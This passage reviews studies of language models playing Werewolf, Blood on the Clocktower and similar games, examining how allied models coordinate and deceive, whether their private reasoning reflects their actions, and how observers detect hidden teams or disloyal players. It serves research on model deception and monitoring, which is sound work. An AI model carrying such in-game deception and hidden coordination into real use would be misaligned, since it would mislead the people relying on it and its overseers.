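Ratings of single models don't show whether some models work especially well together. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tried to find out by ranking the 28 possible pairs of different models. One pair beats another if both of its members win a game that both members of the other pair lose, whatever their roles. Two pairs that share a model are never compared.

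The ranking was inconclusive. Elo ratings ran from 0 to 231, with many pairs only a few points apart. Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals each pair beats, left three pairs tied for first place. A third method, iterative maximal lotteries, sorted the pairs into six groups but could not order the pairs within them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspected that missing data was the cause, because 368 of the 756 entries in their table of comparisons were empty.

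Most of those gaps are unavoidable, though. Each pair shares a model with 12 of the other 27 pairs, so the definition rules out 28 × 12 = 336 comparisons. Of the remaining 420, only 32, about 8%, were missing. A more likely problem is that a pair's results mostly reflect its two members' strength, so pairs with similar combined strength end up even.

Even a clear ranking would have revealed little about cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash would probably rank high as a pair even if they ignored each other, because both are strong models. If a pair won more often than its members' individual strength predicts, that would be evidence of teamwork.

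Their second attempt asks what happens when one model takes another's place in a team. A "coalition" here consists of the models that hold the same role in a game: the two werewolves, the four ordinary villagers, the Seer alone or the Doctor alone. $V(C)$ is the share of games that coalition $C$ won, and $\mathcal{C}_a$ contains all coalitions that include model $a$. The *substitution index*, as printed, is

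$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_a|}\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}_a}\Big[V(C)-V\big((C\setminus\{a\})\cup\{b\}\big)\Big].$$

For each coalition that includes $a$, you take its win rate and subtract the win rate of the same coalition with $b$ in $a$'s seat. You then average these differences across coalitions. If $a$ holds two seats, $b$ takes only one of them.

The formula and the explanation printed beside it have opposite signs. Suppose that $a$ and a partner win 40% of their games as werewolves, and that $b$ and the same partner win 50%. The formula gives 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, but the explanation says a positive value means that replacing $a$ with $b$ helps, so the answer should be +0.10. The reported results fit the explanation, since they show that bringing in Gemini 3 Pro always improves a team, and Gemini 3 Pro also leads every ranking of single models. If Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had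 used the printed formula with their explanation, their strongest model would have looked like the worst replacement. The two terms inside the brackets should presumably be swapped.

Gemini 3 Pro improves every team in every role, whichever model it replaces. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 also help, except when they replace Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini and the two Grok models generally make a team worse. Results for the Claude models are mixed and partly depend on the role.

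This order is nearly the same as before, and for the Seer and the Doctor it has to be. Each is a coalition of one, so the index reduces to the difference between two models' win rates in that role, which is the payoff $u_A$ in the meta-game. Ordinary villagers have partners but don't know who they are. Only the werewolves coordinate knowingly, and for them the index averages over all partners, so it does not show whether a particular pair works unusually well together.

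The index does at least cover teams in which a model partners a copy of itself, but the published findings don't include a comparison between such teams and mixed ones. One simple measure for two werewolves would be

$$I(a,b)=V(\{a,a\})+V(\{b,b\})-2V(\{a,b\}).$$

$I$ is zero if each model just adds its own strength to the team, and positive if copies work together better than their separate strengths predict. There are 36 possible werewolf pairings, eight of them with two copies of the same model, so each pairing would get about 870 games if the games were spread evenly. Interpreting the result would also require knowing whether players could see which model held which seat, because copies would then not need to recognise each other by style. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention pseudonyms only for the self-play games.

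### Votes, survival and credit for a win

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several seemingly more direct measures of teamwork, such as counts of good votes and surviving players, and found that they hardly separated the models. The survival rate of key roles was around 50% for most models. Scores for identifying other players correctly were around 0.65 for all models, and scores for successful voting were close to 1. The margin and speed of victory also barely varied.

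Survival is a poor measure because dying can be good play. A Seer who exposes a werewolf and dies the next night may have won the game for the village, and a werewolf may give himself up so that his partner looks innocent. Votes are also a poor measure, because players usually settle on a target during the discussion and then nearly everyone votes for it, including players who privately disagree. If Ana and Ben are both werewolves and the village turns on Ana, Ben has a strong reason to vote against her too, and his vote will count as accurate. High voting scores therefore show that models can converge on one target, but not which ones are working together.

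A win can't be faked like this, but the whole team shares it. Suppose Carla finds both werewolves and persuades the village to exile them, while Hugo votes as she tells him. Both are credited with the same win. Random seating partly solves this problem. If villages do better when a certain model sits in Hugo's seat, that model is contributing on average. The average doesn't show whether the model reasons well by itself or is good at choosing whom to follow. Following is also a contribution, because Carla's report can't help the village if nobody believes it.

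In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) simulated 100,000 games with the same eight roles, and the results illustrate how much depends on players being believed. When players exchanged no information, the village won 1.2% of the time. When the Seer announced every werewolf she found and everyone trusted her, it won 100% of the time. The 1.2% is far below the 23% for random exile in a village without special roles, presumably because their rules require a majority for an exile and players who vote separately at random rarely produce one. Nearly all the difference that language models can make as villagers lies between these two win rates, though neither extreme resembles a real game.

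### Smaller tournaments, where one model plays a whole team

Werewolf Arena was an early tournament of this kind, with six models from Google and OpenAI that are now long out of date. Its main novelty was that players bid for the right to speak. Before each of the eight turns in a debate, every player bids from 0 (to keep listening) to 4 (to answer someone who has addressed them). The highest bidder speaks, and players mentioned by the last speaker are more likely to win a tie. Players who had just been mentioned bid 4 around 40% of the time. In one game, after the Seer exposed a werewolf, both werewolves bid 4 to defend the exposed one, while the other players bid 0 or 2. Bids can therefore reveal an alliance before anyone has spoken, though in this setup other players apparently learn only who speaks next.

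The models first played within their own family, ten games per pairing, with five on each side. The two winners, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, then played ten games against each other, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out stronger, especially as the village. Including self-play, the tournament had about 100 games. When two players are equally good, one of them will still win at least seven games out of ten about a third of the time. Bailis and colleagues treat their observations from the final as qualitative.

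The final also supports the worry that style can give away a player's team when one model plays the whole village and another plays both werewolves. GPT-4 wrote longer and more formal messages, and its werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round, compared with 1.75 for Gemini's. The Gemini villagers often found this wordy, indirect style suspicious. Bailis and colleagues noticed that both models seemed good at identifying the other team by its style. Some of Gemini's success as the village may therefore have come from recognising GPT-4's style rather than detecting lies.

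They also counted how often the village exiled a werewolf whom the Seer had exposed. It did so after 91% of these reveals when GPT-4o played, 75% for Gemini Pro, 67% for GPT-4 and 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. There must have been few reveals, since 10 and 6 out of 11 would give 91% and 55%. The same model played both the Seer and the villagers, so a low figure could mean an unconvincing Seer or stubborn villagers. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best in the tournament despite having one of the lower figures.

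In 2025, Foaster ran a round robin between seven newer models, again with ten games per pair and one model to a team. Each game has two werewolves and four villagers, including the Seer and a Witch. The Witch can save one victim and poison one player. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who decides tied votes. The election is meant to give them something to reason about on the first day, when they would otherwise have few clues. Unlike Game Arena's werewolves, Foaster's can chat privately at night.

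Each model received separate Elo ratings as werewolves and as villagers, which measure its ability to deceive and its ability to resist deception separately. GPT-5 ranked first by a clear margin, and GPT-OSS ranked last. With six opponents, each model played only about 30 games as the werewolves, and luck alone can shift a win rate over that many games by 18 percentage points in either direction.

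In Foaster's account, Grok 4's two werewolves attack and defend as a unit. In one game, the real Seer exposed one of them, Bob, who replied that he was the Seer and she was the werewolf. His partner Hugo backed him immediately, the last undecided villager believed them, and the village exiled its own Seer. In another game, one of Grok 4's werewolves, Charlie, ran for mayor and got only two votes, his own and his partner's. A village of Qwen3 models noticed this and pointed out that the two also rushed to defend each other. The village exiled one, and the Witch poisoned the other the following night. The werewolves coordinated closely in both games, but a win rate would count one as a success and the other as a failure. These games are hand-picked, so they can't show how often either outcome occurs, but they do show that a low win rate as werewolves can result from coordination that opponents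 easily spot, as well as from poor coordination.

When model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in a small tournament, the circle is often noise rather than evidence that certain models have a special talent against certain others. The full set of Game Arena games contains no such circles. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues redrew samples of 31,472 games, they found an average of 0.047 circles per sample, while samples of 1,000 games contained about two each.

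MindGames, an open competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, was a live arena with four games that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of Game Arena with a narrower focus.

### Separating the speaker from the listener

A tournament can assign credit for a win more accurately if the game is simpler. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Werewolf to a four-player version called Mini-Mafia, with one mafioso (a werewolf), one detective (a Seer) and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a randomly chosen villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three remaining players discuss for two rounds and then vote simultaneously. The detective knows who the mafioso is and the mafioso wants to get rid of the detective,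 so the outcome normally depends on which of them the remaining villager believes.

Costa and Vicente propose that the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d),$$

where $m$ stands for how well the mafioso's model deceives, $d$ for how well the detective's model discloses what it knows, and $v$ for how strongly the villager's model responds to the difference. They get there from three assumptions. Only the difference between $m$ and $d$ matters; the villager's vote is a coin toss if the two are equal; and it is also a coin toss if $v$ is zero. The formula is the simplest expression that satisfies all three.

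For example, if $m-d=-0.6$ and $v=1$, the mafioso wins 35% of games, which is also the average in their data. A more responsive villager, with $v=2$, lowers this to 23%. But if the mafioso is the better speaker and $m-d=+0.6$, the same villager raises the mafioso's chance from 65% to 77%. The parameter $v$, which Costa and Vicente call detection, actually measures how far the villager sides with the more convincing speaker, so a higher $v$ helps the village only when that speaker is the detective.

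They tested ten models in 140 combinations, with 100 games for each. To check the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50%. This corresponds to a typical error of 8 or 9 percentage points instead of about 18. With 100 games per combination, chance alone would produce a typical error of about 5 points. Predictions were least accurate where they gave the mafioso a high chance of winning, which makes sense because the derivation assumes that $m$ and $d$ are not too far apart.

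In every combination, at least two of the three surviving players were the same model, so the check doesn't cover games between three different models. The formula also has no term for which models play together, so the check doesn't test whether copies treat each other differently. If the villager and the mafioso are copies of the same model, for example, the villager might side with the mafioso because they write alike. Costa and Vicente suggest adding a term for the mafioso's name, and a term for shared models could work the same way.

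Names made a small difference. Players called Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players called Diana. Speaking order had a larger effect. Detectives won 71.7% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall, and mafiosos gained about 6 points from speaking last. An advantage of this size could easily decide a close ranking in a tournament that doesn't vary the order.

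Larger or better-known models did not always get higher individual scores. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 50.6%, no better than chance. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4's detective ally, Diana, announced at once that Bob was the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that Bob seemed defensive and that it was leaning toward believing Diana, but then voted to eliminate her. With an ordinary win rate, this loss would count against the detective as much as the villager.

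GPT-5 Mini was the best detective in Mini-Mafia, revealing what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games. The worst, Llama 3.1 8B, never revealed that it was the detective in 69.9% of games, which left its ally to guess. In Game Arena, GPT-5 Mini came last and weakened its team in every role, including Seer. It faced a different and probably stronger set of models there, but the role was also different. The Mini-Mafia detective always knows who the culprit is, has to tell only one listener, and never has to survive another night. A model that reliably passes on what it knows can still be a poor Seer in Game Arena, because the Seer also has to choose whom to investigate, decide when speaking up is worth the danger, and persuade several players who may be listening to a false Seer as well.

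## How allied players coordinate, seen in transcripts

Transcripts can sometimes show whether two werewolves planned an exile together or just happened to vote alike, which a win rate can't. They contain the accusation, the reply and, in some harnesses, the message one ally sent the other beforehand. But anyone who reads hundreds of games looking for clever teamwork will find some, so researchers who describe a striking game should also report how often that kind of play occurs.

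*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), one of the earliest studies of this kind, had GPT-3.5 play every seat in a seven-player game. The roles were two werewolves, two villagers, a Seer, a guard with the Doctor's power and a Witch like the one in Foaster's games. The researchers did not train the model. Each prompt contained the rules, the last fifteen messages, the model's own summary of the game so far and, in some games, a suggestion drawn from earlier games.

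One study of Werewolf dialogue describes four behaviours. Roughly, a player may side with someone who claims to be the Seer (trust), an accused werewolf may accuse the accuser (confrontation), a player may hide their role (camouflage), and someone may steer the others' votes (leadership). When only the village players received suggestions from earlier games, the number of times the werewolves used camouflage changed too, even though their own setup stayed the same, so a team's behaviour in a transcript depends partly on its opponents.

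Xu and colleagues describe these behaviours as emerging by themselves, but their prompts included some basic human advice on how to play well, so the model may partly have been following instructions. All four labels can also describe a player acting alone. A werewolf can hide his role without helping his partner, so camouflage alone is not evidence that two werewolves are cooperating.

### Two conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower

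Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Werewolf but more complex, and every role has its own power. The evil team has a Demon, who kills a player each night, and minions who help. Evil players know each other from the start. The good team wins by executing the Demon, so losing a minion hurts the evil team far less than losing the Demon. Players can also talk to each other privately, which Game Arena's werewolves cannot do.

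*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. Patel spent about $20,000 on building the harness and running the models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads the ranking, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. By the Elo formula, Astra should win about 92% of games between the two.

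Patel published the gap without a margin of error. On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, the top two models have ratings of 1747 ± 105 after 34 matches and 1743 ± 101 after 26. If Patel's ratings were equally uncertain, the true gap could be anywhere from about 290 to 570 points, and Astra would still win between 84% and 96% of games.

It is less clear what Astra is better at. Patel sees progress in long-term coherence, coordination between agents and strategic reasoning, but a win rate does not separate them. A model that only kept better track of who had claimed what would also win more often. The two leaders on Clocktower Radio have almost the same rating, yet one won 74% of its matches as the evil team and the other 58%. That difference may be luck, given how few matches they played, but models with similar ratings can still differ in how well they conspire.

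Patel's two detailed examples show more about coordination. In the first, copies of Astra played the evil team against copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Harper was the Demon, and Alex was a minion called the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after he dies.

1. Harper claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil.
2. Alex suggested in a private whisper that Harper accuse him. He called himself "expendable" and pointed out that an Undertaker, a good player who learns the role of anyone executed, might then confirm the accusation.
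3. Harper accused Alex, and the village executed him.
4. The real Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron, so Harper's information must have been genuine.
5. Harper was now the most trusted player in the game. He went on killing good players at night until the evil team won.

The plan worked because the Undertaker told the truth. Harper falsely claimed to be the Investigator, but the only part of the claim that anyone could check was correct. Alex had also predicted how an honest opponent would use truthful information. His whisper is unusually good evidence of coordination because in it he explained the reason for the accusation before it was made.

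In the second game, copies of Opus 5.5 played the evil team against copies of Opus 4.6. Harper was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the good team lose immediately. Jules was the Demon. One minion, whom Patel calls the heiress, would become the new Demon if Jules died.

Harper had already talked the village out of executing him by warning that his death would end the game. With his encouragement, the village then correctly turned its suspicion to Jules. The heiress noted in her private reasoning that she would inherit Jules's role and that the village would have no way of knowing. Instead of defending Jules, she joined the accusers and proposed that the village execute Harper the next day if the game did not end after Jules's execution.

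This sounded like a fair test to the villagers. Executing the Demon normally ends the game, so if the game continued, Jules would seem innocent and Harper would look like an evil player who had misled everyone. Harper accepted the deal because he was sure Jules was the Demon. He was right, but the game would continue anyway because the heiress would take over as the Demon. If the village then kept its promise, it would execute Harper, who was the Saint, and lose at once. Jules used his last words to remind everyone to hold Harper to the agreement.

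Jules could have picked up this plan from the heiress's public proposal, so the two may have coordinated without any private message. The trap also needed the village to overlook the possibility of an heir. Opus 4.6, the older model, overlooked it here, but a stronger opponent might not have.

Patel admires these plays but also finds limits in the models' long-horizon strategy and reasoning. The benchmark is a one-person project without peer review, and he chose these games because they impressed him. They show that some current models can carry out a deception that needs two players and several days, at least against these opponents. They don't show how often models try this or how often it fails. Someone could measure that by going through all 386 games and counting how often a minion offered to be accused, how often the village believed the accuser, and who won afterwards.

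### How often werewolves vote for each other

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games against each other. Its Werewolf games had six players. One model played the two werewolves, and another played the four villagers, who included a Seer and a Witch. Every pair of models played six games, with each model playing the werewolves in three of them, for a total of 270 games.

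| Model | Village votes for a werewolf | Expected from random voting | Werewolf votes for own partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 42% | 8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65% | 41% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 40% | 9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 59% | 40% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 36% | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 43% | 11% |
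| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 43% | 36% |

With the three GPT models, village votes hit a werewolf 67% to 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for random voting. Werewolves voted for their partner at most 8% of the time. The smaller models did much worse. A werewolf voting at random would choose its partner in 20% to 25% of votes, depending on how many players were alive. Gemma3-4B's rate was within that range and Qwen3-1.7B's was above it, so these two models apparently did not use their knowledge of who their partner was.

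A werewolf needs little skill to avoid voting for its partner, because the prompt names the partner. Qwen3-4B almost never voted for its partner, yet when it played the villagers, it did no better than chance at finding werewolves. A low rate of votes against partners is therefore a sign that the model keeps track of its team, but not that the two werewolves have a plan.

The rate is probably low because a sacrifice would rarely have helped under this version's rules. If the werewolves kill someone on the first night, two werewolves are left against three village players. Ignoring the special roles, a village that exiles at random wins from there only 2/15 of the time, so the werewolves win about 87% of the time. The low rate could also mean that the models spare their partners even when a sacrifice would help the team, which would be a strategic weakness.

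If one werewolf makes sure the village exiles the other, the survivor will face two village players after the next kill and have a 2/3 chance of winning if the village then exiles someone at random. The sacrifice would help the werewolves only if the trust it earned raised that chance above 87%. A sacrifice probably earns less trust here than in Game Arena, because this version keeps players' roles secret after they die, so a werewolf who helps exile his partner gets no public confirmation that he was right.

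In Clocktower, sacrificing Alex hurt the evil team much less. The team needed Harper to survive, but Alex's power didn't depend on his staying alive, and the Undertaker could confirm that the accusation was true. Whether sacrificing a partner is a good move depends on the rules, so we can't treat the vote rates reported by He and colleagues as a general measure of how willing models are to do it.

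Even in their version, a werewolf loses almost nothing by voting for a partner whose exile is already certain. A useful count would include only votes cast in that situation, which Game Arena's vote measures don't isolate either. GPT-5-mini never voted for its partner in 58 votes as a werewolf, but its werewolves won 89% of their games against the other models, so their partners may seldom have been in serious trouble. The sample is also small, since a model that voted for its partner 5% of the time would still cast no such votes in 58 about one time in twenty.

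Never voting against a partner could become a weakness against opponents who study the votes. If the moderator reveals that an exiled player was a werewolf, the village can look back at who voted to exile him. If werewolves never vote against each other, all of those voters must be innocent.

### When allies act too much alike

He and colleagues also tested written strategy guides, and two of them show how allies can harm each other by following the same good-sounding advice. GPT-5-mini wrote both guides from the rules alone and revised them twice. In each test, every player on one team received the same guide, and the other team was GPT-5-mini without a guide.

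The Werewolf guide recommended "probe votes", in which a player announces a vote against somebody to see who defends them. In 95% of games, both werewolves announced a probe vote on the first day. The villagers noticed, and cast 82% of their votes for werewolves, compared with 68% in games without guides. The werewolves' win rate fell from 37% to 18%.

The other guide was for The Resistance, of which Avalon is a variant. It told the two hidden opponents, called spies, to sabotage every mission that included both of them. When both did so, they exposed each other, and a single saboteur would have been less conspicuous. With the guide, they sabotaged 38 missions together, compared with 15 without it, and won one game out of 60 instead of about a third.

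Two allies running the same model with the same instructions often need to act differently. One should sabotage the mission while the other supports it, or one should accuse while the other keeps quiet. Without a private channel or an agreed rule for dividing these jobs, they can easily make the same choice, so a team's moves can be very similar but poorly coordinated.

Advice can also help a hidden team. When GPT-5-mini wrote a guide after reading ten of its own Werewolf games, its werewolves' win rate rose from 37% to 67%. The guide's recommendations included building a consistent persona before lying and making narrow claims that are easy to maintain. The same method made little difference in Spyfall and The Resistance, so the skill seems specific to Werewolf.

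### Coordination on the village side

Villagers have to coordinate in public, so their teamwork is easier to trace. A study by He and colleagues replayed Werewolf games with the same role assignments but no discussion phase. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other village players' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. The werewolves won 73% of these games, up from 56% with discussion.

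Removing discussion also removes a model's chance to reason in writing before it votes, so in a third set of games He and colleagues replaced each speech with private reasoning. The werewolves still won 69% of these games. GPT-5-mini's villages won 96% of games with discussion, 30% without it and 22% with private reasoning instead. The village depended on what players told each other, much of which was probably the Seer's findings.

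More talk does not always help, though. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Crew members carry out tasks on a map while impostors, the equivalent of werewolves, try to kill them. When somebody finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. Each game had four to eight players, including up to three impostors.

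Crews that ejected more players won more often, but crews that held more meetings or spoke at greater length did not win noticeably more often. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that talk has to lead to decisions. This is plausible, but part of the connection is automatic, since ejecting every impostor is one of the two ways for the crew to win. The results also don't contradict those of He and colleagues, who removed discussion altogether, because a village may need one useful speech from its Seer and gain nothing from a longer debate. The games also differ in that an Among Us crew has no Seer whose report could identify an impostor.

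### What hidden teams give away

Milkowski and Weninger also classified what players said. Most utterances by both sides were directives, such as proposing that everyone check a certain room. Impostors made slightly more claims about what was true, including denials and explanations. When they deceived, they mostly gave vague or hedged answers that they could defend later, and they rarely lied outright. Deception increased under social pressure but was not reliably linked to winning.

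Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the models' training for truthfulness conflicts with the demands of the game. That may be true, but vague answers are also sensible play for an impostor because they are harder to disprove than an invented alibi. All 1,100 games also used one model family, released in 2024. The Demon in Patel's game, by contrast, claimed a specific role and made a specific accusation.

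Detecting deception is difficult partly because somebody has to decide which statements are deceptive. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), models play eight-player Werewolf and label their own statements. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted a fact, changed the subject or invented something. The other players record how suspicious they find the statement.

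The published figures are hard to reconcile and too unreliable to show how often werewolves lie. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of werewolves' turns. The detailed results cover only 324 statements, although 100 games with an average of 32.4 statements each should have produced about 3,240. In those results, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive.

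Even so, self-labelling can't identify a hidden team, because ordinary villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often hedge or leave things out, and the labels count omission as deception. The players' suspicions didn't identify the werewolves either. Average suspicion was 53% for the werewolves, 55% for the Seer and 61% for the Doctor. A player keeping a secret for the village can look as evasive as one protecting a partner.

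Agarwal and colleagues also write that werewolves found each other almost 59% suspicious despite knowing they were allies, but this looks like a misreading of their table. The table leaves out how players of the same role rated each other, and the only figure that matches, 58.7%, is the Doctor's suspicion of werewolves.

### Sounding like a werewolf

In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask whether werewolves speak differently from villagers, without trying to determine which statements are lies. They analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Each game had twelve players, four of them on the werewolf side. They compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because special roles affect what players say, as when a Seer talks about investigations. They also adjusted for the model and the length of each statement,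 because some models are wordier than others.

The first analysis counted words from a dictionary prepared in advance. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, referred to other players more often, and used less aggressive language. The differences are tiny. For certainty, the gap is one extra dictionary match in about 1,350 words, which no player could notice in a single speech.

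Werewolves also scored as more emotional, but the difference almost disappears without the Chinese word *tai* ("too"). A werewolf who calls two matching reports "too much of a coincidence" scores as emotional, although he is just questioning the evidence.

Three people then rated 392 statements without knowing who had made them. They gave werewolves higher scores for using emotional emphasis, defending themselves at excessive length, presenting themselves as trustworthy, and drawing attention to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 3, excessive defence scored 0.42 points higher for werewolves. The dictionary analysis showed no difference in defensive words, so the raters were probably responding to how much a player explained rather than to particular expressions.

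Five language models also tried to tell werewolves from villagers after seeing two labelled examples of each. On 480 single statements, half of them by werewolves, they were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a judge would raise many false alarms in a real game, where most players are not werewolves. If a third of the players are werewolves, everyone speaks equally often, and the judge is right 70% of the time for both sides, then for every 100 statements it would correctly flag about 23 by werewolves and wrongly flag 20 by others. Only about 54% of the flagged statements would be by werewolves.

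Even a correct flag would not prove a lie. Werewolves know their partners, have a different goal and expect accusations, and any of these can change how they speak even when everything they say is true. Harper's accusation of Alex was true, and it was the most damaging statement in the game. A villager who confidently accuses the wrong player says something false without lying. To establish a lie, a researcher has to compare what the speaker said with what the speaker believed. This is easy when a werewolf claims to be the Seer, but hard when a werewolf says somebody seems nervous.

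Cui and colleagues also gave six models the same public conversation and asked each to write the next speech, once as a villager and once as a werewolf told to speak like a villager. The werewolf speeches expressed more certainty and used more emotional emphasis. The shared conversation can't explain this difference. But the prompts changed both the player's identity and the instructions for speaking, so we can't tell which mattered.

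None of this tests whether players can identify two allies from the relationship between them. Cui and colleagues left out the werewolves' private talk at night and looked at statements one at a time. Two allies' behavior together may reveal more than either's behavior alone, as with the two Grok 4 werewolves that a Qwen3 village caught in Foaster's tournament.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is its reason

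Private reasoning seems to offer a way around these problems, since a model may write down that it is lying and why. For example, before the heiress in Patel's second game supported Jules's execution, she wrote that she would inherit his role. Her plan was specific and matched what she did next. The odd condition she proposed makes sense only if she was counting on inheriting the role.

That still doesn't prove that the text caused the action, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for a choice it would have made anyway. Sometimes the text and the action disagree, as in Claude Sonnet 4's vote against its own ally in Mini-Mafia. A researcher could test the connection by replaying the same moment many times with the reasoning removed or altered. If the heiress made the same proposal without first writing about inheriting the role, that would suggest her written reasoning didn't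 produce it.

The timing of the explanation also matters. In WOLF, a model explains whether its statement was deceptive only after making it, so the explanation can't have influenced the statement. The model is interpreting its own words much as an observer would, except that it knows its role. Villagers' high rate of self-reported deception shows how much this interpretation can depend on what the model thinks "deceptive" means.

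Messages between allies are better evidence of coordination than private reasoning, because an ally can read a message and act on it. If Harper accuses Alex after reading Alex's whispered suggestion, and would not have done so otherwise, the two have coordinated, even if neither model's written reasoning is accurate. Replaying the game without the whisper would test whether Harper would have made the accusation anyway.

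## Experiments that change one thing in a Werewolf game

Removing Alex's whisper and replaying the game would be a controlled experiment, because only the whisper would change. Researchers have run such experiments on other parts of the game, including the discussion, one player's goal and the wording of a speech. If two sets of games differ only in that one change, the change must have caused any difference in the results that is too large to be luck.

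An early experiment, *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), compared games with and without discussion. Language models played characters locked in a house with a killer. The others could win by finding a key and escaping, or by voting to banish the killer. In games with discussion, every survivor made a statement after each murder, before the vote. When GPT-3 Curie, a small early model from OpenAI, played, the group banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without. With GPT-3.5 the figures were 43% and 32%. O'Gara gives no margins of error, but with 100 games per condition, the 95% interval for the gain from discussion is about 9 to 35 points for Curie and −2 to 24 points for GPT-3.5, so the GPT-3.5 result could be due to chance.

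Discussion also made some witnesses vote less accurately. Curie players who had seen the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion, but only 70% with it. They already knew who the killer was, so the killer's denials probably misled some of them. Discussion still helped overall, because players who had not seen the murder identified the killer 22 percentage points more often with it. GPT-3.5 witnesses always voted for the killer, with or without discussion.

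O'Gara also kept the innocent players' model fixed and changed only the killer's. The more advanced killer escaped banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that stronger models deceive better. But the comparisons reuse the same 16 pairings of killer and innocent models, and 16 of those 18 comparisons were between GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and a GPT-3 model as the killer. GPT-4 escaped more often than GPT-3.5 against only one of the four groups of innocent players.

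### One disloyal player

Discussion helps a village only if its members want the village to win. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) changed one player's goal but not their role or powers. The player was either loyal, selfish (caring only about staying alive) or hostile (wanting their own team to lose). They tried each goal in each of the four roles, with GPT-5 mini and three open models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B, where "B" means billion parameters). They ran 30 games per combination, using rules from Werewolf Arena.

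When everyone was loyal, the village won about 71% of games. With Qwen, it won 70% when a particular villager was loyal, 73% when that villager was selfish and 33% (95% interval 19% to 51%) when the villager was hostile. The selfish villager is a useful control because it shows that giving a villager unusual instructions does not always hurt the team.

A hostile villager, Seer or Doctor lowered the village's win rate with all four models. In each of these twelve comparisons, the probability of so large a difference would be less than 5% if the player's goal had no effect. The comparisons are not independent, though, because Fauchard and colleagues reused loyal games as the baseline for several roles. If a model's village happened to be lucky in those games, all of its disloyal players would look more harmful than they were.

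One hostile villager can do so much damage partly because exile requires more than half of the votes. If the werewolves kill a loyal player on the first night, seven players remain and four must agree. The hostile villager sides with the two werewolves, so all four loyal players must vote for the same werewolf to exile one. If that villager were loyal too, one of the five could vote for the wrong player and the werewolf would still be exiled.

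Hostile Seers did the most damage, lowering the village's win rate by up to 57 percentage points. Some of them gave true reports first, then used the trust they had earned to spread false ones. Selfishness mattered most in the Doctor. Selfish Doctors running on Gemma protected themselves 70% of the time, compared with 15% for loyal ones. With Llama, a selfish Doctor reduced the village's win rate from 67% to 40%, but with 30 games per condition, even that drop was not statistically significant.

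A hostile werewolf, who wants the village to win, made no detectable difference with three of the four models. This is surprising, since such a werewolf could expose its partner. Perhaps villagers don't believe a confession, or the hostile werewolves argued badly.

The other players hardly ever noticed a disloyal teammate. Fauchard and colleagues asked them twice a day whether anyone was a "Rogue", a player whose real goal differed from their role's goal. For every model, goal and role, the players answered "no" more than 90% of the time. They also voted against disloyal players about as often as against loyal ones.

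But the rules made detection hard. Hostile players changed whom they voted for far more than how they talked, and in this version votes are secret and the moderator never reveals a dead player's role. Villagers might do better if they could see who had voted to save a werewolf. Fauchard and colleagues also don't report how often players named a Rogue in games that had none, so the few correct answers may be no more common than false alarms.

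They compared the players' private reasoning with their public statements by turning both into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The reasoning fell into clear groups by goal, while the public statements overlapped. Part of this difference may arise simply because players often repeated their assigned goal at the start of their reasoning. The public statements also changed a little with the goal. Loyal Seers revealed their role or reported an investigation in 53% of their statements, compared with 37% for selfish Seers and 45% for hostile ones. These counts rely on a list of typical phrases, so they show the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

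The hostile villager behaves much like Emma in the invented example, who spares a werewolf because the same model plays both. But Fauchard and colleagues ordered their villager to be disloyal, so their experiment measures how much damage a disloyal player does but not how often a model would be disloyal without being asked.

### A player who wants to be exiled

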